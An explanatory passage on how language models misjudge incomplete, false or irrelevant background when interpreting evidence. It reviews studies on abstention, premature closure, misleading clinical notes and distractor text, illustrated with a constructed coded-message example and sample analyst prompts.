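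With the invented figures used earlier, the message and the glossary together put the odds of a drug order at 20:9, a probability of 69%. If "pay cash" and "don't tell Marco" are equally likely in a drug order and in a message about a surprise present, and the missing lines are 100 times as likely when the man is buying clothes as when he is ordering drugs, including those lines lowers the odds to 20:900, or about 2%. The probability with no background was 10%, so the analyst would have been closer to the right answer without the file.

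A file can also be one-sided because someone chose which lines to include. Three suspicious messages prove little if a detective picked them out of 10,000, so the file should record how the detective chose them.

Models can make a file one-sided too. In the pilot study *WORTH Benchmark* (2026), models selected evidence from a story in which a sentence casting suspicion on someone appeared next to one supporting an alibi. They selected the first in 25 of 37 runs and the second in none. This is one pair of sentences in one story, and the first contained several pieces of information, so it may have been useful for other reasons. But if the next stage receives only what a model selected, an alibi can be left out before anyone weighs it. According to *DLawBench* (2026), models in legal consultations may take a client's account as the premise and present the result as a professional conclusion.

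### Treating a gap as a "no"

Someone who reads the partial file might also point out that nobody in it mentions a receipt. How much this matters depends on how much of the conversation the file covers. Suppose 80% of the group's drug orders lead to a later message confirming the handover, against 10% of its messages about clothes. If the file contains a random share $c$ of the later messages and no confirmation appears, the likelihood ratio of that absence is

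$$\text{LR} = \frac{1 - 0.8c}{1 - 0.1c}$$

With the complete conversation ($c = 1$) the ratio is 0.22, which counts considerably against a drug order. With half of it the ratio is 0.63. With none of it the ratio is 1, so the absence of a confirmation isn't evidence either way. If the sender deleted confirmations on purpose, the missing messages are not a random selection, and little can be inferred about them even from a nearly complete file.

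Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, tested whether models can tell when a fact's absence from a record means "no" and when it means "unknown". They wrote 2,500 pairs of records. Both records in a pair listed the same facts, came with the same question, and did not mention the thing asked about. One record covered everything the question concerned, so the correct answer was "no". The other was partial, or complete only for something narrower, so the correct answer was "unknown". With no special instructions, Qwen3.5-9B wrongly answered "no" for 37% of the records where the correct answer was "unknown", Claude Haiku 4.5 for 41% and Gemma-4-12B for 76%.

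Min and colleagues also tried a prompt that explained when a "no" is justified and told the model to reason step by step. With this prompt, the three models got both halves right in 95% to 100% of the complete-and-partial pairs when the records stated whether they were complete, but in only 6% to 15% when the type of source merely implied it. In the latter case, they usually accepted the complete source correctly but treated the partial one as complete too. The 40 or so lines on either side of a keyword hit are a partial source of this kind, and a model may treat them as complete if an analyst pastes them into a prompt without explanation. All three models are small, and stronger ones may make this mistake less often.

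Telling a model to answer "unknown" when in doubt reduces one kind of error but increases another. For Qwen3.5-9B, the share of unjustified "no" answers fell from 27% to 13%, but the share of needless "unknown" answers rose from 13% to 31%. *ClosureBench* (2026) also found models leaving an answer open, or asking for more information, when the record was complete enough to justify a "no".

### Judging whether the facts are sufficient

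More facts do not always bring a case closer to an answer. Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When to Stop Asking* using medical scoring systems, where "enough" facts can be defined exactly. One of them, CHADS₂, estimates stroke risk in patients with an irregular heartbeat. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two points for an earlier stroke. A total of 2 or more means high risk.

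If some items are unknown, the total has a lowest possible value $S_{\min}$ and a highest possible value $S_{\max}$. With a threshold $\theta$, the case is determinable if

$$S_{\min} \geq \theta \quad \text{or} \quad S_{\max} < \theta$$

An 80-year-old with heart failure already has 2 points, so the patient is at high risk whatever the missing items are. A patient with high blood pressure but no heart failure or diabetes, whose age and history of stroke are unknown, could score anything from 1 to 4, so that case is undeterminable. Learning that the patient is 68 narrows the range to between 1 and 3, which still spans the threshold.

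Watanabe and colleagues used 15 scoring systems to build 120 pairs of cases. In each pair, one case was determinable and the other was not, but both were missing the same number of items. They asked five models which case had enough information. Then they added one relevant fact to one of the two cases, such as the age of 68 above. The added fact never changed the correct answer. In other versions, they added irrelevant text instead.

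Attraction is the error rate when the added text goes to the undeterminable case minus the error rate when it goes to the determinable one. A model that favors the longer list of facts will make more errors in the first situation and fewer in the second, so its attraction will be positive. If the added text merely confuses the model, both error rates should rise about equally and attraction should stay near zero. Negative attraction means the model avoids the case with the added text.

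The table gives results without reasoning and with the highest reasoning setting tested. Error rates are percentages, and attraction is in percentage points. The irrelevant text was about as long as the relevant fact.

| Model | Errors before any addition | Attraction of a relevant fact | Attraction of irrelevant text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 34.2 → 1.7 | +29.2 → +3.3 | −20.8 → 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.5 → 12.5 | +16.7 → +19.2 | −16.7 → −0.8 |
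| Qwen3.5-27B | 34.2 → 10.0 | +26.7 → +19.2 | −35.8 → −10.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37.5 → 16.7 | +8.3 → +13.3 | −34.2 → +2.5 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 37.5 → 20.0 | +14.2 → +18.3 | −19.2 → −4.2 |

Reasoning made all five models much more accurate and removed most of the effect of irrelevant text, but not that of relevant facts. In three of the models, the attraction of relevant facts was slightly higher with reasoning. GPT-5.5 did best, but it made only two errors in one condition and six in the other, too few to show whether any bias remained.

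Watanabe and colleagues call this factor coverage bias, the tendency to treat the number of relevant facts as a sign that there are enough of them. But each added fact also narrows the range of possible scores, so the models may instead have been choosing the case that looked closer to an answer. The choice would be wrong either way, but the remedy might differ.

The models had to choose between two cases, and the prompt gave them neither the scoring table nor a method. Watanabe and colleagues did not test whether the bias appears when a model judges a single case, as an investigator would ask it to. If it does, a long list of facts about the sender's job, friends and movements could make a model more likely to interpret the shirt message, even if none of those facts explains its wording.

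### How often models decline to answer

Other tests let models decline to answer. *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (Handler, Bedi and Shah, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 990 medical exam questions, half of which had the correct option deleted. The models could pick an option or abstain. When the correct option was missing, they picked a wrong one about 70% of the time. A stricter prompt, telling them to abstain unless they were "highly confident" that one option was clearly correct, lowered the rate to 48%. Four of the models lost only about one point of accuracy on the intact questions. Grok 3 improved most, from 75% to 29% on one of the two exams, but lost more accuracy. Claude Opus 4.7 still picked a wrong option about 65% of the time.

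Handler and colleagues also used questions from patients that physicians had marked as lacking necessary context. When a question contained no sign of danger, the models answered without asking for more information in 73% to 96% of cases. When a question suggested an emergency, they failed to send the patient to urgent care in only 5% to 36% of cases. The two rates measure different things, because a model could send a patient to urgent care without noticing that any information was missing.

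*LexPilot* (2026) found that in Chinese civil cases, three models told people about missing details in 4% to 7% of replies and simply predicted the verdict in 34% to 41%.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *PROSE*, tested missing evidence more directly by editing Chinese criminal cases so that the text either omitted the decisive facts or contained only the accusation. The small model Qwen3-8B-Base still found the charge established in 63% of these cases in one collection and 85% in another. After training on thousands of matched cases in which one decisive condition had been changed, the model was about 99% accurate on further cases of the same design. But it did worse than before on the cases with missing evidence, finding the charge established in 97% of them in the first collection and 94% in the second. It had apparently learned to spot the kind of edit used in training.

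Some benchmarks make answering with too little context look safer than it is. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) summarises earlier research in which large models tended to answer wrongly instead of abstaining, but were still often right because they had learned the fact in training. Models can't rely on training for facts specific to a case, such as what was on a suspect's phone.

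Adding "undetermined" to the list of answers is of limited help on its own. In *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026), four models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, checked claims against evidence and could answer "supports", "refutes", "conflicting" or "not enough evidence". For 150 of the claims, there was evidence on both sides. The models chose a side on 59% to 64% of these when the prompt only named the four labels, and on 21% to 48% when it defined "conflicting" in detail and gave three examples.

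Those claims had conflicting evidence. Xu also tested claims with too little evidence, but the main set contained only 35 of them, and GPT-5.6 Terra chose a side on three of those. On a second, artificial set, three of the four models chose a side more often when evidence was lacking than when it conflicted.

In a separate conversation, Xu asked the models only whether the evidence was materially two-sided. The two models that gave usable results classified the evidence as two-sided for about two thirds of the claims on which they had wrongly chosen a side. An analyst might therefore learn more by asking about gaps and conflicts separately, before asking for a conclusion.

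### Closing a case too early

An investigator who lacks a fact can usually look for it, so the test of restraint is whether they stop at the right point. For *Not Until the Evidence Says So*, Bi, Wang and Ma (2026) built 731 cases from official reports on transport accidents, chemical accidents and vehicle defects, and from server failures at an internet company. For the reports, GPT-5.6 Sol separated facts from analysis and conclusions, turned the facts into short items with neutral titles, and removed sentences that hinted at the outcome.

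The model under test starts with a few items and the titles of the rest. It requests items to read over at most 15 rounds, then either closes the case by naming a cause or leaves it open and lists what is missing. The main results come from 64 cases based on official reports. In 41 of them, the investigators could not determine the cause.

Bi and colleagues count a conclusion as overstated if it presents something as established when the evidence only suggests it. In one case, a small plane failed to climb and hit trees. A later test found a weak cylinder, but nobody had supervised the test, and the maintenance records were unavailable. The cylinder may well have been the cause, but the evidence did not establish it, and the official finding was a partial loss of power for undetermined reasons. The untrained Qwen3.5-9B took the cylinder as proof of a serious engine defect and treated the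 cause as settled.

Two models judged the answers, and their figures differ widely. All values are percentages.

| Model investigating | Overstated, according to GPT-6 Sol | Overstated, according to Claude Sonnet 5 | Closed when the cause was determined | Left open when it was not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 97 | 81 | 81 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 91 | 55 | 100 | 59 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained on worked investigations | 35 | 11 | 45 | 94 |
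| The same, after reinforcement learning | 38 | 20 | 81 | 85 |
| GPT-6 Sol | not judged | 5 | 78 | 85 |

GPT-6 Sol's 5%, which represents about three overstated answers, may be too low. Because GPT-6 Sol was the main judge, only Claude Sonnet 5 judged its investigations, and Sonnet was lenient. On 50 answers that three models all judged, Sonnet rated 28% as overstated, while GPT-6 Sol rated 70% and Grok 4.7 rated 72% that way. GPT-6 Sol had also written the worked investigations used for training, with access to the official analysis, and Sonnet's reference material included GPT-6 Sol's earlier answers. The other four models rank in the same order under both judges, so the difference between trained and untrained models is better supported than any single percentage.

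Training for restraint made the model more reluctant to commit itself, and it closed only 45% of the cases that it should have closed. It was still about as good at finding causes. GPT-6 Sol judged that it named the right cause in 56% of its answers, compared with 54% before training. An answer of "undetermined" is of little use to an investigator unless it also identifies what to look for, but only 32% of the trained model's answers that left a case open named specific missing evidence, whereas Gemini's always did.

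Reinforcement learning, which rewarded only correct decisions about whether to close, brought the closing rate back up to 81%. But the right decision can be partly guessed from the type of report. For example, most of the US aviation cases ended undetermined, while most reports from the four accident boards named a cause. A rule based only on the source would have done about as well as the best trained model.

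Bi and colleagues took 23 cases with a determined cause and removed all the evidence on which the conclusion rested. For comparison, they removed the same number of other items. Gemini closed 100% of the cases when the other items were removed and still closed 93% when the essential evidence was removed. The untrained model went from 93% to 87%, the model trained on worked investigations from 52% to 26%, and GPT-6 Sol from 83% to 35%. After reinforcement learning the drop was smaller, from 77% to 61%, so some of the improved accuracy may have come from relying less on the evidence. With only 23 cases these differences are uncertain, and GPT-6 Sol had an advantage because the essential items were the ones it had cited.

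### Working with an incomplete file

A scoring system has a fixed list of items, so anyone can see which are missing, but in an investigation the analyst has to write the list. For the shirt message, it might include what the man collected, what he paid, whether real shirts changed hands and what he wrote in other apps. It is best to write the list before reading the model's answer, because the answer will make some gaps look unimportant.

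The person who assembled the file should then state what it covers: which phones and apps, which dates, which search terms, and whether anyone deleted messages. The model can't reliably work this out from the messages, and the results of Min and colleagues suggest that an explicit statement makes a large difference. A prompt could put it first:

> This file contains messages from one app on one phone, 1 to 14 March, selected by keyword. It does not cover other apps or deleted messages.
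> List the facts that would settle whether this message is a drug order. For each, say whether the file confirms it, rules it out or does not cover it.
> Then answer "drug order", "clothes", "something else" or "undetermined". Choose "undetermined" if a missing fact that could reasonably exist would change your answer. If so, name that fact and say where it might be found.

The last instruction adapts the definition of a determinable case. It needs the word "reasonably" because in an open investigation someone can always imagine a fact that would reverse the conclusion. In the example, the messages in the other app could reasonably change the conclusion. The man could have written about collar sizes there, which would make a drug order very unlikely, or complained about the quality of the cocaine, which would make it nearly certain. The answer should be "undetermined" until someone has read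 those messages. An analyst should also try the prompt on messages whose meaning is known, to check that the model doesn't choose "undetermined" for everything.

If the model reaches a conclusion, the analyst can remove the fact it cites as most important and run the prompt again in a new conversation. Without the glossary, the answer should change from "drug order" to "undetermined". In a second rerun, the analyst can remove an unrelated fact instead, and the answer should stay the same. Each version needs several runs because answers also vary by chance. If the answer stays the same after the first removal, that does not prove the model ignored the fact, because other evidence in the file may be strong enough by itself. For example, if the man also wrote "the coke was good", the analyst would have to remove that message along with the glossary.

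## When the background is false or irrelevant

In the leaving-present case, every message in the file was genuine, and the file was misleading only because other messages were missing. Files can also contain false statements. A detective may have misread "white" when compiling the glossary, or filed one man's phone record under another man's name. Nearly every file also contains true material that is irrelevant to the question, such as 40 messages about a football match.

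A false glossary is hard to detect in the shirt example because the five words contain nothing to check it against. Chest X-rays make a better test because the image itself is evidence, and a radiologist can establish what it shows. Researchers can keep the image fixed and change the accompanying text, so that any systematic change in the answers comes from the text.

### False notes beside an X-ray

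Lee and colleagues built *MC-CXR* in this way. For each of 240 cases, a radiologist confirmed the finding on the current image and chose a different, plausible finding that the image did not show. Ten models then picked one of twelve labels, first from the image alone and then with one piece of reliable or misleading context added. The misleading texts kept details such as location and severity but changed the finding. The misleading earlier X-ray came from another patient, and the misleading arrow pointed away from the finding. This gave 2,522 test items.

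The table gives averages across the ten models, in percent. A flip is a correct image-only answer that became wrong.

| Context added to the image | Flips, reliable version | Flips, misleading version | Misleading flips that landed on the suggested finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's reason for the scan | 31.3 | 45.6 | 64.2 |
| Earlier report | 28.1 | 60.9 | 64.7 |
| Preliminary note on this scan | 13.3 | 78.1 | 85.3 |
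| Earlier X-ray | 29.2 | 35.7 | 18.0 |
| Arrow on the image | 42.4 | 61.7 | 16.5 |

Even the reliable context flipped many correct answers, so some of the flips under misleading context are probably ordinary instability. For the preliminary note, the false content clearly did most of the damage. For the earlier X-ray, it hardly mattered whether the image came from the same patient or a stranger. (The comparison is rough, because most of the reliable items were real records that may have matched the current image only in part.)

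Across all flips, 74.6% of those caused by misleading text were to the suggested finding, compared with 17.6% of those caused by misleading images and arrows. If flips were spread evenly over the eleven wrong labels, about 9% would be to the suggested finding. Text seems to influence these models more than images do, but it also names the finding more clearly. A note can state that the patient has pneumonia, while an arrow doesn't name any finding. To be misled by another patient's X-ray, a model first has to recognise pneumonia in it, and these models usually failed to recognise the finding in the current patient's X-ray.

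The main weakness of the test is that the models read images poorly. GPT-5.5 identified the finding from the image alone in 30.4% of cases, so its flip rates are based on 73 cases. The weakest model, Llama-3.2-11B, did no better than guessing among the twelve labels, so its 20 correct answers were probably mostly luck, and a lucky guess can change for any reason. However, excluding the models that scored below 20% barely changed the gap between text and images.

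The test format may have worsened the problem. The models had no option to answer "cannot tell", and the three commercial ones ran with minimal reasoning. One radiologist chose all the findings, and a second, who reviewed 51 of the cases, did not consider 20 of the suggested findings clearly plausible.

#### When following the note pays

A model that reads X-rays this badly may be right to follow the note. GPT-5.5 chose the correct label in 70.8% of cases with the reliable note and 10.8% with the misleading one. If a share $q$ of a hospital's notes is reliable, its accuracy with notes is

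$$70.8q + 10.8(1-q)$$

which exceeds the 30.4% it achieved without them once $q$ is above about one third. With earlier reports, where the figures were 41.2% and 15.4%, at least 58% would have to be reliable.

But the radiologist had written the reliable note from the finished report on the same scan, so the note already contained the answer. The 70.8% therefore shows that GPT-5.5 can take an answer from a note, but it is weak evidence of how the model reads an X-ray with help. If a doctor writes the note and then asks the model for a second opinion, the model may only repeat the doctor's own.

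### When the text replaces the image

Another study shows that a gain from added text can easily be mistaken for better image reading. In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 1,000 chest X-rays, half of them abnormal, with text from the patients' records. The models had to classify each scan as normal or abnormal. Restrepo and colleagues then replaced either the text or the image with that of a patient with the opposite status. The table shows the accuracy of three of the models.

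| What the model received | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray with its own text | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| X-ray with conflicting text, scored by the X-ray | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Text with a conflicting X-ray, scored by the text | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Text only | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| X-ray only | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.50 |

Adding text to the X-ray raised GPT-5's accuracy from 0.67 to 0.83, but it also scored 0.83 with the text alone, so the gain doesn't show that the history helped it interpret the image. If a reader ignored the X-ray and was right 83% of the time from the text, they would be right 17% of the time when the text came from a patient of the opposite status. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro scored almost exactly that. MedGemma's accuracy also fell with conflicting text, from 0.76 to 0.28, despite its medical training.

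The design of the test probably encouraged models to rely on text. The correct answers come from labels derived from radiologists' written reports. Restrepo and colleagues describe the text given to the models as the report in some places and as the clinical history in others. If it was the report, the models were given the text from which the answers were derived. That would explain the high score for text alone, but models still should not ignore an X-ray that contradicts the text.

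Their harmful flip rates are less trustworthy than the accuracies. They define the rate as *MC-CXR* does, and report 0.619 for GPT-5 under conflicting text. But GPT-5's accuracy fell from 0.83 to 0.18 on the 1,000 cases, so at most 180 of its roughly 830 correct answers stayed correct, and at least 650, or 78%, flipped. Gemini 3 Pro's reported rate of 0.660 makes sense if the flips were divided by all 1,000 cases, but GPT-5's would still be too low, because that calculation gives at least 0.65.

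Some models make little use of the image even when they are given no report alongside it. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, audited eight open-weight systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a scan shows a given finding. They kept the question fixed and swapped in another patient's X-ray, for which the right answer was either the same or the opposite. A perfect reader would change its answer exactly when the right answer changed.

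Gemma-4-26B kept 78% of its initially correct answers when the swap left the right answer unchanged, and changed 54% of them when the swap changed the right answer, so it was using the image, though unreliably. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed 15% of its answers when the right answer had changed and 14% when it had not. LLaVA-Med-7B answered "yes" to every question.

A language model that received no images scored 55.3% overall, higher than two of the systems that did receive them. On a subset in which every finding was present, it scored 91.8% because nearly all its answers were "yes". On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored between 50% and 73%. The audit included none of the leading commercial models.

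### Irrelevant material

Irrelevant facts do much less harm to strong models. Restrepo and colleagues also placed up to five invented earlier reports before the current X-ray and its text. With all five, accuracy fell from 0.86 to 0.84 for GPT-5 and from 0.86 to 0.85 for Gemini 3 Pro. It fell further for weaker models, from 0.79 to 0.66 for LLaVA 1.5 and from 0.85 to 0.71 for MedGemma 1.5.

They call these reports irrelevant, which fits a knee X-ray or a wrist ultrasound, but one of the five was a contradictory earlier chest X-ray. All five also gave the opposite result to the current scan, so an abnormal chest scan came with reports of normal knees and wrists. The weaker models may have been misled by the repeated word "normal" as well as distracted by the extra text.

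Alloula and colleagues had models judge requests to a chatbot. They also found that irrelevant text hardly changed most models' average scores. But individual answers can change even when the average barely does, as happened when questions were rephrased.

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, looked for such changes by putting about 10,000 tokens of made-up words before questions from four benchmarks. They asked each question 20 times with the made-up words and 20 times without them, and subtracted an estimate of the change that chance alone would produce. They measured how far accuracy fell on the tenth of questions with the largest drops.

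| Model | Change in average accuracy, in points | Drop on the worst-affected tenth, in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −0.9 to +0.6 | 4 to 12 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.1 to +0.4 | 7 to 26 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −3.6 to 0.0 | 12 to 53 |

The ranges cover the four benchmarks. Other questions became easier by similar amounts, so the averages barely moved. Random web pages and unrelated earlier questions also made GPT-5.4's answers unstable. More text tended to increase the effect, and more reasoning partly reduced it.

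An analyst would find it hard to predict which messages are at risk. Ambiguous questions were no more likely to be affected than clear ones, and the questions that one model got wrong because of the nonsense were mostly different from those that another got wrong. The best clue was whether the model answered a question sometimes correctly and sometimes incorrectly without the nonsense. Answers to those questions tended to change more, although the link was modest. This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which a small shift in the scores reverses an answer only if the two candidates had nearly equal scores.

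#### How an unrelated sentence gets into the answer

Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured such shifts inside small open models in *The Intrusion Pathway*. In their running example, a model completes "The capital of Germany is", and the table shows how adding a sentence before the prompt changes the score $z$ of the word "Berlin".

| Text placed in front | Change in the score of "Berlin" |
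|---|---|
| Germany's capital city is Berlin. | +4.8 |
| The capital of France is Paris. | +1.8 |
| Calculator. | −0.2 |
| Computers are useful. | −1.1 |
| Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently. | −2.3 |
| The capital of Germany is Munich. | −2.6 |

The remark that computers are useful lowers the score of "Berlin" by 1.1, which cuts its odds against any word whose score stays the same to about a third ($e^{-1.1} \approx 0.33$). The longer remark lowers the score nearly as much as the false statement about Munich, though it doesn't suggest a different capital. The sentence about France helps, probably because it shows what kind of answer the model should give.

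Kukreja and colleagues traced part of the drop in accuracy to a few attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to the point where the model chooses the next one. When an irrelevant sentence came before the question, these heads attended to it, and the information they carried from the question supported the right answer less. Blocking about ten heads from attending to the added text restored 57% of the lost accuracy on average. This method requires access to the model's internals, which users of commercial models don't have.

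The errors that result can look reasonable. In an example from *Stochastic Chameleons* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2025), the small model Llama-3 8B correctly gives French as the original language of the film *A Secret*. After a sentence about the Honda Civic, it answers "Japanese", which is a language, as the question requires, but comes from Honda's home country. Cheng and colleagues checked 500 candidate answers that appeared only after an unrelated sentence, and 71% combined the right type of answer with some feature of that sentence. Llama-3's accuracy fell only from 47.2% to 43.1%, but 38.3% of its answers changed. If a model analyzing a chat log were asked where two men met, it could make this kind of error by naming a place from an unrelated message. The answer wouldn't look odd, because the question asks for a place.

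A detail about one person can also influence what a model infers about another. Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, had five small open models choose "he" or "she" for a mechanic who calls a customer about a finished repair. They then added a sentence in front that referred to the customer as "he" or "she". Neither sentence indicates the mechanic's sex, but the models became more likely to use the customer's pronoun for the mechanic. In most of the models, the customer's pronoun predicted the choice better than anything else measured, including stereotypes about the job.

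Simply copying the last pronoun could not explain the results in 19% to 52% of the sentence pairs, depending on the model. The test has no right answer, and Kumar and colleagues did not check whether people do the same. Still, a model has many chances to mix people up in a log where several of them discuss each other.

### Long files and look-alike passages

Irrelevant material does the most harm when it resembles the evidence. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of added text on eleven tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro's combined score fell by 9% with a random document, by 20% with an unrelated chat history, and by 38% with a passage written to resemble the question without helping to answer it. The combined score is a harmonic mean, so the worst results affect it most, and the effect varied greatly from test to test. Look-alike passages lowered the score from 87.7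 to 83.2 on competition mathematics and from 84 to 33 on questions that combine facts from several news articles.

In these noisy conditions, accuracy fell as the models reasoned for longer, which seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues' finding that reasoning helps. Both could be true, because a look-alike passage gives a model something to reason about and made-up words don't. Models also tend to reason longer about harder questions, which they would more often get wrong anyway.

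Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, filled prompts of up to 128,000 tokens with one document that contained the answer and a varying mixture of look-alikes and filler. A small share of look-alikes caused most of the damage. In one test with Qwen2.5-7B, 58% of the total loss in performance had occurred by the time look-alikes made up a tenth of the added documents.

Their explanation is that documents compete for a fixed amount of attention, through the same kind of formula that turns token scores into probabilities. Suppose the right document has a score of 9, each look-alike 8 and each piece of filler 1. With 100 other documents, $h$ of them look-alikes, the right one receives this share of the attention:

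$$\frac{e^{9}}{e^{9} + h\,e^{8} + (100-h)\,e^{1}}$$

The share is 97% with no look-alikes, 21% with 10, 5% with 50 and 3% with 100. Removing half of the look-alikes from a prompt that has many would therefore help little, and Gao and colleagues recommend keeping them out from the start. They tested only open models, and real attention is much less regular than this.

An investigator can't follow that advice exactly. Gao and colleagues knew which document held the answer, but an investigator reading a chat log may not, and a message that looks like a distraction may be the one that matters. A keyword search also returns irrelevant messages that look relevant, because it selects for matching words. Asking about one message at a time, with its own conversation and glossary, is more practical than pasting in every exchange that mentions shirts.

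#### Length or competition

It is less clear whether length alone does harm. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) reports 126,473 trials on five small open models. A single statement giving a rival value for the fact in question multiplied the loss by 9 to 110, and more rival statements increased it further even when the length stayed the same. The amount of attention the evidence kept explained 35% to 58% of the variation in the loss across trials, while length explained only 2% to 8%.

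Tests of larger models also find worse results with longer inputs, but most don't separate the effect of length from the effect of competing statements. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), all 26 models tested at both lengths were less accurate with 128,000 tokens than with 32,000, by a median of 10.4 percentage points. Most also invented more answers about things the documents never mentioned. In *XL-DocBench* (2026), GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse on longer documents even though they can take in a million tokens. Longer documents usually contain more competing statements, which may explain much of the decline.

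*Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) reports that several leading models handled simple tasks well with 128,000 tokens but failed badly on harder ones. Training can reduce the harm from irrelevant documents. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that such documents lowered its model's scores by 30% to 40%, but by only 10% after the model had practised on questions with irrelevant documents attached.

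### Why ignoring all background is no cure

A model that ignored everything except the X-ray would never be misled by a note. But it would also miss accurate information in the notes, and radiologists normally consult the patient's history and earlier scans because these improve their reports. So a low flip rate doesn't prove that a model is good. LLaVA-Med-7B, for example, said "yes" every time, so its answer never changed when the X-ray did.

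The shirt message shows what partial trust would look like. With the invented figures used earlier, a sound glossary makes the wording 20 times as likely in a drug order as in a message about clothes, and a worthless one leaves the ratio at 1. If the analyst gives the glossary a probability $r$ of being right, the likelihood ratio of the message is

$$\text{LR} = 20r + 1(1-r)$$

A doubtful glossary should still change the interpretation, but less than a reliable one. Starting from odds of 1:9, the probability of a drug order rises to 69% if the glossary is certainly right, 54% if it is as likely right as wrong, and 24% if it has only a 10% chance of being right.

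An older study, *From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025), suggests that models don't adjust so neatly. It tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o on science questions with true, false or irrelevant passages. With irrelevant passages, which should leave confidence unchanged, GPT-4o's average stated confidence fell from 93% to 86%, while its accuracy fell only from 73% to 70%. With false passages, its accuracy fell to 67.5%, but its confidence was still 88%. Both models became more confident when a passage cited a reputable or recent source, though they weren't always more accurate. Those passages all contained the right answer, so the test can't show whether naming the source protects a model from a false passage.

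Telling a model to put the evidence first doesn't seem to be enough either. Restrepo and colleagues found that an instruction to prioritise the image over the text made no meaningful difference. Lee and colleagues tested two instructions with GPT-5.5 on the 73 X-rays it had originally read correctly. With a misleading note, the flip rate was 76.7% under the baseline prompt, 75.3% when the prompt named the image as the primary evidence, and 41.1% when it told the model to prefer the image if the context disagreed. With misleading earlier reports, that last instruction lowered the rate from 54.8% to 37.0%.

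An instruction about conflicts may work better because it tells the model what to do when the background and the evidence disagree. But Lee and colleagues did not repeat the test with reliable notes, so GPT-5.5 may have started to ignore all notes. The same instruction could be harmful for a coded message. The literal reading of "two white shirts" conflicts with the glossary, so a model that preferred the message would ignore the glossary entry that explains it.

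### Finding out what the background did

The simplest check is to have the model read the evidence alone, in a separate conversation with no background in the prompt. Telling GPT-5.5 to look at the image first had no effect while the note was still there. The analyst saves that answer, adds the background in a new conversation and compares the two answers. A change doesn't prove an error. The glossary is meant to change the reading of the shirt message from "cannot tell" to "drug order", but the change shows that the conclusion now depends on the glossary, so someone has to check the glossary.

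Like the glossary entries, every other background fact should come with its source, and with a date as well. The model may not weigh them well, but the analyst needs them to judge how far to trust the fact, and an earlier X-ray report may have been correct when the doctor wrote it and out of date a month later. A prompt could include:

> Background, with the source of each item:
> 1. "White" means cocaine, according to an informant on 3 March. No seizure confirms this.
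> 2. "Shirt" means a one-gram packet, based on two packets seized on 9 March, an hour after an order for two shirts.
>
> If an item conflicts with the message or the conversation around it, describe the conflict before you answer. Then give the reading you would choose if that item were false.

Having the model cite its evidence also helps. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, numbered the lines of long documents and had models list every line that an answer rested on. This exposed correct answers with missing or irrelevant support. The models sometimes left out lines when an answer needed two facts, and their citations became much less reliable when the text contradicted what they had learned in training. If an answer about a message cites only the glossary and the man's record, an analyst can see that the model cited no support from the conversation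 itself.

The most direct test is to swap in false background on purpose, as the X-ray studies did. What should happen depends on the message:

| What the analyst replaces | Message | Expected effect on the reading |
|---|---|---|
| The glossary, with one in which "white" and "shirt" are ordinary clothing terms | "two white shirts, same place" | It changes |
| The glossary, in the same way | "two grams of coke, same place" | It stays the same |
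| A drug conviction, with a clean record | Either | The meaning of the words stays the same |

If the second message becomes innocent under the false glossary, the model is following the background against plain evidence. If the first stays a drug order, the model is probably relying on something else in the prompt. The analyst should also test a reworded but equally true glossary, for the same reason that Lotfinia and colleagues used two kinds of swap. If the answers change as often with the reworded glossary as with the false one, they are merely unstable. The analyst should label the false versions clearly and keep them out of the case file, where a later search could pick them up as facts.

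## When the prompt suggests the answer

A false glossary misleads a model about what the words mean. A prompt can also push it towards an answer without adding any fact about the message, as these versions of the shirt question do:

| Kind of suggestion | Example |
|---|---|
| Loaded comparison | "How much more likely is a drug order than a message about clothes?" |
| Presupposition | "How many grams is the sender ordering?" |
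| Assigned role | "You are a narcotics detective looking for dealers. What does this message mean?" |
| Prior verdict | "An expert has already confirmed that this is a drug order. Do you agree?" |

All four are leading prompts, ranging from a mild hint to an explicit statement of the answer. Researchers have tested each kind, but not on coded messages or on the newest models of late 2026.

### Comparative words and presuppositions

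Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025), in *More or Less Wrong*, studied the mildest kind of suggestion using arithmetic, where the right answer is not in dispute. They wrote 300 problems about two people's spending, time or distances, and asked six models in use in May 2025 whether the second person's total was less than, more than or equal to the first's. Some prompts were neutral. Others contained "more", "less" or "equal", either in the question or in a passing remark, for example that one person often spends more.

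The table shows how often two of the models gave a particular wrong answer when they had to reply in one word. Each figure is a percentage of the problems for which that answer was wrong.

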